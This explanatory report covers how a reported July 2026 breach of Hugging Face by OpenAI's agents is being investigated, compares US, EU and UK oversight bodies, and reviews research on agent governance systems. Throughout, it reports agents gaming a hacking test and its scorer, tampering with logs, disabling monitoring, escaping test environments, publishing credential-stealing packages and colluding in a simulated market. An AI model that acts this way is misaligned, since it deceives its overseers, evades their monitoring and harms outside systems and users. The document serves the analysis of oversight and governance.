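The United States has no regulator for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. So when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no single body was responsible for finding out why. OpenAI investigated itself and gave outside researchers access for six days. Federal and state officials opened inquiries under general laws, and California's attorney general sued. The European Union already has a regulator for such companies, and members of Congress have proposed two very different designs for an American one.

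### OpenAI investigates itself

OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company had almost all the evidence, including the models, the logs and the engineers who had designed the test. It published a technical report in August. It also called the breach a "warning shot" and promised tighter controls on agents and more isolated test environments (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

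An internal inquiry can start within hours, and OpenAI's staff know its systems better than anyone outside. But OpenAI is in a similar position to the Post Office when it considered reviewing Horizon. If OpenAI's investigators find that managers ignored warnings, they create evidence for anyone who wants to sue the company.

California's complaint uses two of OpenAI's own disclosures against it. The company admitted to the attorney general's office that its agents had slipped out of its control in tests more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers' lawyers may now advise their clients to look less hard for such failures and report less.

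### Six days on the premises

Three outside researchers examined the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI defined this period as the scope of the incident, according to Greenblatt’s (2026) summary of the same title. The agents took four hours to find a way of cheating on every task in the hacking test. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments took part in the unsanctioned communication.

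Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is useful evidence that the company did not censor the report, but it does not show whether the researchers would have reached other conclusions with more time or a wider scope.

They also had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A longer visit would have let people check more of it.

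The researchers set out to explain what the agents had done and why. California's lawsuit centres on a different question, whether OpenAI's managers should have approved the test. Nobody on the team could accuse the company of breaking the law or compel a manager to answer questions.

### The federal inquiries

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so it probably covers more than the breach. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the breach that month. A Senate committee can compel evidence and propose laws, but it cannot find a company liable or fine it.

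If the FTC concluded that OpenAI had deceived the public about its safety practices, its commissioners could issue a complaint and later judge the case themselves, or they could sue in federal court. The FTC usually cannot obtain a fine for a first deception that breaks no specific rule or earlier order, so the most likely result would be an order to stop the deception.

The Department of Justice could bring a criminal case. In commentary that appears alongside *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, LawAI argues that prosecutors should test whether the federal computer crime statute covers breaches by AI agents. It accepts that courts would find it hard to decide whose intent counts when no person told an agent to break in.

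### California sues

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, runs an office that both investigates and prosecutes. After announcing a formal investigation of the breach, the office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November Bonta filed a civil suit in San Francisco Superior Court.

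One claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The other claim is public nuisance, a harm to a community or a considerable number of people, traditionally something like polluted water or a blocked road. Bonta argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value in unsafe testing.

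He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of them, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But the court could count individual misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeal court counted Johnson & Johnson's misleading communications about a medical device, and upheld about $302 million in penalties under this law and a related one.

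OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the published reports and strengthened safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general. The complaint has some force if other developers took similar risks, but it is a weak defence because prosecutors rarely have the staff to charge everyone at once.

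Bonta sued before he knew the full facts. His office said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, and in the complaint he blamed the company's lack of transparency for the uncertainty about how much harm OpenAI may cause. A lawsuit can continue the investigation, because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision. It also publicly commits the attorney general to a view of the case while much of the evidence is missing.

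A judge independent of Bonta will decide the case. OpenAI will probably not get a jury on the main claims, because the Seventh Amendment, on which *Jarkesy* rests, does not apply to state courts, and California's supreme court ruled in 2020 that judges decide penalty cases under the Unfair Competition Law. No court had ruled on either claim by 23 November, when The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) described the account of the case in Bonta's newsletter.

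If Bonta wins, someone will have to check whether OpenAI is obeying the order. A judge can punish disobedience as contempt, but is unlikely to know whether a test environment is properly isolated. The court could appoint a technical monitor, who would need much better access than the researchers had in August.

The attorney general's office is also less detached from OpenAI than an ordinary prosecutor would be. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that the office helped oversee OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, told the company that it had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products, and has been building its own AI oversight programme. That experience should help the office's lawyers understand the evidence, but it also gives them a reason to blame the company for anything their own supervision missed.

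Other states could reach different conclusions from the same facts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a group of 15 states wants answers about the breach. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot's effects on users.

### The assessors OpenAI invited

In the same week as California's suit, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with agreed access to its models, records or staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Anthropic had committed to a similar programme.

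ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each assessor will examine, and Mother Jones reports many of the limits:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may question and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
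| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access on agreed terms, narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training | Only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Details still vague; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

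OpenAI chose the four organisations and often approves the individual researchers. Depending on the task, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, including some unreleased ones. They can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information.

The sharpest dispute is over conversations with staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees point out what outsiders have missed. A worried engineer is also unlikely to approach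 an assessor if the company will hear about it first.

Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed along with two other safety employees, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop. He may have a grievance, but he knows the subject well because he was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the breach. Mother Jones, which is also critical, discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

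OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can seek official statements about what they learn informally. Some restrictions are reasonable, since a stolen model could do more damage than a weak assessment. But the risk of theft justifies limits on copying model files more than limits on talking with an engineer in OpenAI's own building.

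METR proposed in October that outside experts studying unreleased models should ideally be able to use much the same code and infrastructure as the company's own researchers on such topics, from the code that trains the models to the tools for simulations. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's actual assessment would be narrower. AVERI, an auditing institute led by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, also published a proposed standard, a framework with four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). OpenAI could at least state which level each assessment is meant to reach.

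The arrangement reverses the NTSB's party system, because the developer sets the terms and outsiders take part at its invitation. OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but that agreement is voluntary, so neither the government nor the assessors can require better access. Anthropic's commitment has the same weakness, because the company can narrow or withdraw it.

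Embedded assessors can still be valuable because they may see a problem during training, months before a prosecutor could learn of it. But their work covers only part of investigation, and a public body would need independent powers to follow up what they find.

### Europe's regulator

The EU AI Act gives one body most of the powers that are split among several bodies in the United States. The European Commission, working through its AI Office, is the only enforcer for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models and require access to source code. If it suspects a violation, it sends the developer its preliminary findings and considers the reply. It can then fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer for refusing.

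The Commission therefore investigates, charges and makes the first decision, subject to review by the EU courts, as it does in competition cases.

A scientific panel of independent experts adds an outside check at the start of this process. It can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the "systemic risk" category, which carries stricter duties. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Commission can classify a model after such an alert or on its own initiative. The panel cannot force the Commission to act. The Commission may also appoint panel members to evaluate a model, but it should avoid choosing those who raised the alert, because they would be testing their own suspicion.

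A developer can contest the classification, eventually in court. Novelli and colleagues regard this as a necessary check on the Commission, but warn that rich companies could use such challenges to delay the stricter duties. They also compare giving AI regulation to the Commission, a separate agency, or a combination of the two. They favour the combination, with a Commission department working alongside agencies that have some independence from it. The EU instead put the AI Office inside the Commission, which also promotes European industry.

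The Hugging Face breach exposed a weakness in how the Commission learns of incidents. Developers must report "serious incidents", but LawAI points out that the Act defines these as involving death, damage to critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or harm to property or the environment. A break-in that damages nothing physical may not qualify. The Commission's guidelines extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind the courts. It is also unclear how far the Act applies when a developer uses a model only internally, as OpenAI did with the model mainly responsible for the breach.

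OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office anyway. It did not report that in May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public store of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Commission's wide powers are of limited use if it does not know when to apply them. LawAI suggests rewarding companies that report, perhaps by protecting them from sanctions, as pilots are protected.

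The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the breach. Nobody yet knows how quickly it will use that power or how closely the courts will check its technical judgements.

### State audits and a British tester

California divides the work among more bodies. SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Accusation and judgement are well separated, because only the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, while a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

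Investigation is the weak part. LawAI explains that three of the four kinds of reportable incident apply only if someone has suffered physical harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A developer's report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The emergency office cannot demand a technical investigation or a second report.

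LawAI wants the state to let that office compel records and testimony, examine systems with the help of outside experts and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. The attorney general can already investigate under his general powers, as Bonta did, but his office does so to decide whether to sue. An emergency office with its own powers could look for causes even when nobody had broken a law.

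Newer state laws are meant to fill the gap with private auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Illinois also adopted a law in 2026 that relies on outside audits. Auditors can visit regularly, before anything has gone wrong, and a state can use their skills without hiring hundreds of engineers.

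Auditors' reliability depends a lot on who chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited polluted less. Independence is probably more important for auditors of AI, because judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, and a vague standard leaves an auditor more room to please a client.

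Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government, so developers do not pay it. It tests models, often before their release, and publishes some of its results. It cannot bring charges against a developer or stop a release. Developers may share more with a tester that cannot punish them, much as pilots did with NASA. But developers can also refuse access, and Britain has no frontier AI regulator to act on what the institute finds.

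### The FRONTIER Act and the Department of AI

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Every company that trains a model above a set amount of computing power would have to publish information about the model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also need an annual independent audit. The largest, perhaps five companies, would have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to check whether developers meet safety requirements.

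These organizations would investigate continuously and would have to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of finding signs of a catastrophic risk. The secretary of commerce could then restrict or suspend a model, including one that the developer uses only internally. A first order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The government would have to prove its case at an expedited hearing. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

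The bill separates routine investigation from the other functions, but lets the secretary make the accusation, make the first decision and order the shutdown. The secretary would not have to act on a warning, and the department would have no subpoena power to check it. A verifier that depended on the developer's fees might hesitate to send a warning that could shut down its client. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the auditors remained independent, which might reveal such a problem but would not correct it.

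The FRONTIER Act would also displace state laws on AI transparency, audits and incident reports. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office expects the act to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill leaves general state laws in place, so Bonta could probably still bring a suit like his current one, but he would lose the reports and audits that state law provides.

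Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter bill in September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

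The department would both write the rules and judge whether each system met them, so it would have to examine the systems or rely on someone who had. Prison sentences would still require a federal prosecutor and a criminal court. US law protects developers seeking approval less than it protects someone accused of a violation, because section 554(d)'s rule separating investigators from decision-makers does not cover applications for initial licences. An official who had spent months looking for faults in a model could therefore advise privately on whether to approve it, unless Congress added a stricter rule.

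Requiring approval also changes who suffers from delay. OpenAI can keep operating while Bonta's case is pending, unless a judge orders otherwise. But a developer that needs the department's approval for a model has to wait for the decision, and so does anyone who would have benefited from the model. Sanders and Casar accept that delay because they think the alternative could be catastrophic.

Neither bill is close to passing. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and both bills, like the incident-board bills, will have to start again when the new Congress begins in January. Even if that Congress passed one of them, President Trump, who has resisted broad federal oversight of AI, could veto it.

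### One fast regulator or several bodies?

Speed is the strongest reason for a single expert regulator. OpenAI's agents found a way to cheat in four hours and attacked Hugging Face within days. California sued four months later. A regulator with engineers on site and the power to order a pause could have intervened during the attack, if someone had been watching the right logs.

Few people have the skills for this work, and AI companies can pay them more than any government can. Spreading them among 15 attorneys general, the FTC and several new offices would probably leave each one short of expertise. OpenAI would also have to answer similar questions many times, and no single official would see all the answers.

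Having many investigators does not guarantee independent checks. The outside researchers, the attorney general and the AI Office all depend heavily on logs OpenAI kept and facts it chose to report. If the logs are incomplete, all of them may make the same mistake. One investigator with the power to demand the original evidence could be more useful than five who must rely on the company's account.

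A dispute in the same year between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which LawAI describes, showed the danger of concentrating power. The department wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models, and Anthropic refused to permit domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain, and on 3 March he formally did so, calling it a supply chain risk. Hegseth made the accusation while leading the department that was the company's dissatisfied customer. He also decided the case, within days, and his department carried out the decision.

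A federal judge in California then concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but an appeals court in Washington, which considered a different statute, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. It ruled that a company can be a risk without any bad intent. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to hear the case again, and LawAI's commentary sides with the company. The episode shows that one official can impose a serious penalty on a developer much faster than a court can settle whether he should have.

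A new AI regulator could act just as quickly against a company that had annoyed the president. A Supreme Court decision in 2026 ended removal protections for agency officials, so Congress can no longer do much to protect the regulator's head from dismissal. An administration friendly to a developer could just as easily tell the regulator to leave it alone. If there were no other regulator and federal law had displaced the state rules, few others could step in. A state attorney general from another party would not have to follow the administration's instructions.

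The best division of powers therefore probably depends on the measure. One expert body should be able to demand evidence and order a short pause, because both are urgent and fairly easy to reverse. A court or separate tribunal should decide heavy fines, long suspensions and bans, where a mistake could ruin a company or leave a dangerous model running for years. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this than the Department of AI bill, but it would need subpoena power, and someone other than the secretary who first ordered a suspension would have to make the final decision on it. States should also keep some power to sue, in case the federal body does nothing.

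### Gaps and overlaps

Many bodies can look into a developer's conduct, but several need the developer's permission, and those that can compel evidence mostly do so after harm has occurred. Three American authorities could bring separate cases over the same breach. No American regulator has a specific power to stop a dangerous frontier model immediately, so an attorney general would have to persuade a judge to issue an emergency order. The last three rows of the table show what the two bills would add.

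| Body | Investigation | Charging | Adjudication | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full access to its own evidence | None | None | Can pause its own models |
| Embedded assessors | With OpenAI's agreement | None | None | None |
| Senate committees | Can compel evidence | None | None | None |
| FTC | Can compel evidence | Yes | Some cases; courts decide others | Usually through the courts |
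| Department of Justice | Yes | Yes | None | Through the courts |
| California attorney general | Can compel evidence | Yes | None | Through the courts |
| California emergency office | Receives short reports | None | None | None |
| State-law auditors | Regular checks | None | None | None |
| State courts | None | None | Yes | Orders, backed by contempt |
| EU scientific panel | Can alert the AI Office | None | None | None |
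| European Commission | Can compel evidence and test models | Yes | First decision | Fines and restrictions |
| EU Court of Justice | None | None | Reviews decisions; can change fines | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests with developers' agreement | None | None | None |
| Proposed verification organizations | Continuous checks of about five companies | Must refer catastrophic risks | None | None |
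| Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act | Receives reports; no subpoena | Yes | Decides on suspensions, with a hearing | Can suspend models |
| Proposed Department of AI | Would have to assess advanced systems | Courts would try crimes | Approves or refuses deployment | Can withhold approval |

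## Dividing the same roles among AI agents

California sued OpenAI four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. AI agents can do damage much faster than a prosecutor can respond, so several researchers have proposed policing them with other software. In their designs, one component detects a breach, another decides what should follow, a third carries out the decision, and people hear the final appeal. Most of these designs have not been built. Experiments so far show that outside controls restrain agents better than instructions do, but they provide less evidence about whether the roles need to be separate.

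### An agent that splits its orders

Suppose the factory owner gives an AI agent access to the company's bank account so it can buy parts for his presses. It may spend up to £10,000 on an order without asking him. One afternoon it places two orders of £6,000 with the same supplier. A monitoring program reports that the agent may have split one purchase to stay under the limit. A second program reads the report, along with the agent's explanation that another press broke down after the first order, and decides whether the agent broke the rule. If it did, a third program lowers the agent's spending limit. The owner can reverse the decision.

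The reasons for using separate programs resemble those for using separate officials. An agent that checks its own orders may approve its own mistakes, and a monitor that can also freeze the account will halt the factory's purchases whenever it raises a false alarm. But the same supplier may have built all three programs on the same AI model, and the owner can change the settings of each. An inspector and a judge usually have different employers, training and experience, while the programs may differ only in their instructions.

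### A public list of rules and penalties

In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues built and tested a system of this kind, which they describe in *Institutional AI*. The system is based on a public file, called a governance graph, that lists the states an agent can be in and the permitted moves between them. An agent begins as "active". Evidence of a breach can move it to "warning", then "fined", then "suspended". An agent can return to "active" after a set time or by behaving well, and a fined agent can earn credits that reduce its penalty. The system can impose only the penalties listed in the file.

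A component called the Oracle gathers the evidence by comparing public information about the agents' behaviour with fixed thresholds. It is an ordinary program, not a language model. When an agent crosses the thresholds, the Oracle opens a case and labels it a probable violation. A policy program then requests one of the moves in the file, based on the case and the agent's current state.

The Controller applies the sanction after checking that the rule file allows it, that the agent is in the right state and that any waiting period has passed. It records every step, including the requests it blocks, in a log that the system can add to but not rewrite. The log also includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the rule file, so an auditor can confirm which rules applied at the time.

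The Oracle therefore investigates and charges, the policy program adjudicates, and the Controller enforces. But the policy program adjudicates only by looking up the consequence of a probable violation. The accused agent has no chance to explain itself, and no person hears an appeal.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect agents to respond to the cost of breaking the rules, but not to accept the rules as right. Their condition for deterrence is *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Suppose a company makes a profit of $1,000 a round by competing and $1,200 by colluding. A fine of 35% of its profit would be $420, which deters collusion only if the chance of paying it is at least 48%. If the fine is the whole $1,200, a 17% chance is enough.

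### Fining agents that divide a market

The experiment used a simulated market in which two companies sell the same two products. In each round, an AI agent for each company decides how much of each product to make, and the price falls as their combined output rises. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that agents told to maximise profit in such a market tend to divide it, with each company concentrating on one product. The agents did this without communicating directly or being told to collude.

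Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts banned it. In the third, the governance graph applied, and each agent received a notice each round of its status, the penalties and how to recover. Fines rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200.

The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the six pairings, three used the same model for both companies and three used different models. Each pairing played 15 times under each condition, which gave 90 runs per condition. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far the companies had specialised and how far one of them dominated each product. The baseline for both measures was what would happen if each company made its most profitable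 response to the other.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph lowered the mean collusion score in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, though two agents running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Mixing models from different companies did not reliably prevent collusion.

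The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. It also blocked 244 requests for suspension because the agents had not coordinated for enough rounds in a row. These refusals are the experiment's best evidence of one stage checking another, but the check was a fixed rule that a single program could have applied just as well.

The experiment compares enforced penalties with a written request. No single component detects, judges and punishes in any condition, so the experiment cannot show whether dividing these jobs among the Oracle, the policy program and the Controller made a difference. The collusion score relies on much the same signs as the Oracle's thresholds. Agents could have learned to stay below the thresholds while keeping prices high, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list such gaming as a limitation. Profits fell by 16%,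 which suggests that competition increased, but the fines may account for part of the fall.

A fixed threshold also takes no account of an agent's reasons. The researchers set the thresholds to keep false alarms rare and accepted that the Oracle would miss some collusion in early rounds, which is sensible for a simulated market with two companies. But in a real market, a company that specialises because its factory suits one product would want a chance to explain that.

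### Human judges in AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) has people adjudicate, a role that the market experiment lacks. It is designed for agents with many owners, where no single company can impose rules on all of them. The agents vote on working rules, such as how to divide a job into tasks and each task's budget and deadline, and then bid against one another for the tasks. Software on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, carries out those rules. Each agent can be traced to a human owner, who loses money if the agent breaks the rules.

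A panel of at least five people hears the cases, and nobody with an interest in an agent involved may sit on it. The panel receives evidence but does not run the system that collects it. Software can immediately freeze an agent that departs from its usual behaviour, without waiting for the panel. The panel then makes the final decision on whether to lift the freeze.

The branches are not fully separate. The panel can also amend the "constitution", the basic rules that agents cannot change, so the same people could rewrite those rules and then punish an agent under them. Four official agents register participants, run debates, prepare evidence and turn decisions into code, and the design assumes that they are trustworthy. Ruan and Zhang accept that if the human branch fails and most agents act badly, nothing is left to stop them.

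In March 2026 Ruan had published a related working paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026). It uses "logic monopoly" to mean that one agent plans, carries out and evaluates its own actions, while *AgentCity* uses the term to mean that a whole society of agents does this out of people's sight. The working paper also proposes three branches but divides the work differently. Legislation sets the limits of a task, execution takes place inside protected hardware, and adjudication checks the result before the system releases it or does anything irreversible.

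In that design, a "Judicial DAO", a decentralised organisation that works through a blockchain, handles disputes, whereas AgentCity uses a panel of people. Ruan acknowledges that it is not yet clear when everyone involved would accept such rulings as legitimate. Checking before release should prevent more harm than punishing the owner afterwards, but it delays every task, including harmless ones.

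Neither paper yet provides good evidence that its design works. Ruan illustrates the earlier one with a worked example of a cross-border financial settlement. That paper's opening figures, such as an 84.3% success rate for attacks on agents in one benchmark, measure the problem, not how well the design solves it. Both authors work for the NetX Foundation, whose blockchain the working paper promotes, so they have an interest in the designs' success.

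Ruan and Zhang call all their claims hypotheses. In April 2026 their main experiment was still running, and they had completed only pilot studies with five agents. They plan to run 200 agents through 200 rounds under four arrangements, which add written instructions, then enforceable contracts, then payments and adjudication. This should show how much enforceable contracts add to instructions. But a program with fixed decision rules will stand in for the human judges, so the results will not show whether real people judge such cases well or quickly enough. The design may also be expensive to run, since at the default fees and rewards the system's treasury would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700.

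### A gate between planning and acting

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), a September preprint by an independent researcher, gives the most detailed measurements of gains and losses. In the system it describes, a planner proposes an action on a computer, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor carries out only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate follows fixed rules and does not use a language model. Each approval works once and covers only the exact content the gate examined, so an agent cannot get approval for one action and then carry out another.

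Jing tested eight versions on a set of 313 cases. The main results come from 117 attempts to get a harmful action past the controls and 54 harmless tasks:

| Version | Harmful attempts that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple gate | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox is a barrier in the operating system that limits which files a program can change. It stopped three-quarters of the harmful attempts that got past the four roles, without judging the agents' intentions. It also caused all the refusals of harmless work, because the gate sometimes approved actions in folders that the sandbox did not let the executor use. An owner would have to make the two sets of limits match, or accept that about one harmless task in nine fails.

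Some of the protection comes from having the executor check that the content has not changed since the gate approved it. With this check, the system blocked 90.3% of attempts to exploit an approval, up from 61.3%, but the check made no difference to the other attacks. Most of the other versions of the system differ in several ways at once, so Jing does not attribute the earlier improvements to any single feature.

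The figure of 7.7% also depends partly on a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran a relevant subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had a harmful effect. That rate is almost the same, but these were not the attacks the model had predicted would succeed, so the model is a poor guide to which attacks remain dangerous.

Jing compared the system with three commercial language models instructed to ask for approval before doing anything dangerous. Between 90% and 100% of the harmful attempts got past these models, although Jing tested them on fewer cases. The models might do better in practice, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission. That assumption suits an agent that can approve its own requests, but if a person answered them, some of the attempts would presumably fail.

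The tests also showed that the log lost records when several programs wrote to it at the same time. It lost almost 10% with two programs and 31% with eight. An appeal that relies on such a log could be wrongly decided because the record that would clear the agent is missing. Jing fixed this by making the programs take turns, which made each write about 4.5 times slower. The benchmark revealed this defect and three others that reviewing the design had not, which is a good reason to be cautious about untested designs.

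### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden act

An agent may be allowed to read a confidential report, summarise it and email people outside the company. If it does all three in a row, it leaks the report. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives this as its main argument for having one judge and several enforcers.

Many companies use four security systems that work independently. One controls network connections, one checks identity, one checks the device and one protects data. Each has data on only part of what the agent is doing, so all four may approve steps that together break the rules. The factory owner has the same problem if his monitor examines each £6,000 order separately.

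Tallam would have a single "reasoning plane" act as judge, with access to the agent's whole plan, its past actions, and the chain of people and agents who gave it authority. An agent may do only what everyone in that chain had the power to do, so the owner's purchasing agent cannot gain a higher spending limit by handing the order to another agent. The judge can allow or refuse a plan, narrow the agent's permissions, change the action, wait, refer the matter to a person or undo a step.

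The other four systems then enforce the decision. If one of them must act first and cannot, the action stops. They can therefore block an action the judge has allowed, but they cannot override its refusal.

By this argument, adding checks to a chain helps only if each one addresses the question that matters. Four officials who each examine one payment will not find a pattern spread across all four payments. The drawback of having one judge review the whole plan is that the whole system then depends on that judge. If an attacker controls the judge, the enforcers will carry out its bad decisions. For the seven main threats, Tallam assumes that this has not happened. A company could reduce the risk by having a second judge, who also sees the whole plan, review the most dangerous decisions.

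Tallam has tested the core of the judging software. It limited agents' delegated authority correctly in every trial and made decisions in millionths of a second. The trials show that the software can apply its rules, but someone still has to think of the harmful combinations and write rules against them. Tallam leaves testing the full system with working agents to later research.

### Who owns the agent?

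A court can punish an AI agent's owner for the agent's actions only if it knows who the owner is. But owners may not want every website and trading partner to know their identity. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that splits this knowledge between two government agencies.

An AI agent's owner first proves their identity to a service run by China's Ministry of Public Security. That service sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a body under the country's economic planning agency. The center links the number to the agent and issues a digital credential. A website can then confirm that the agent has a verified owner without learning who the owner is.

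The ministry can match a number to a person but not to an agent, while the center can match it only to an agent. This divides a single investigative power between them, so neither can trace an agent to its owner alone. A legal authority must first compel the center to hand over the agent's number and then compel the ministry to match it to a name.

He and colleagues acknowledge the limits. The agencies report to different bodies, but all are "arms of one state", and a state that can compel both can identify anyone. The mathematics does not prevent an improper search. He and colleagues argue that the split at least leaves records at two agencies, which makes a search easier to notice. That helps only if someone independent can see the records and object. The Ministry of Public Security also runs the police, so some investigators who want a name may belong to one of the two agencies meant to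 restrain each other.

They compare this with a cryptographic system in which several parties must each contribute part of a key. They accept that the cryptographic system would resist abuse better, but point out that the state would probably appoint those parties too. Tracing an agent may also fail to show who was responsible. A person can register an agent on someone else's behalf, and agents created by another agent may share its key, so the evidence might identify only the group.

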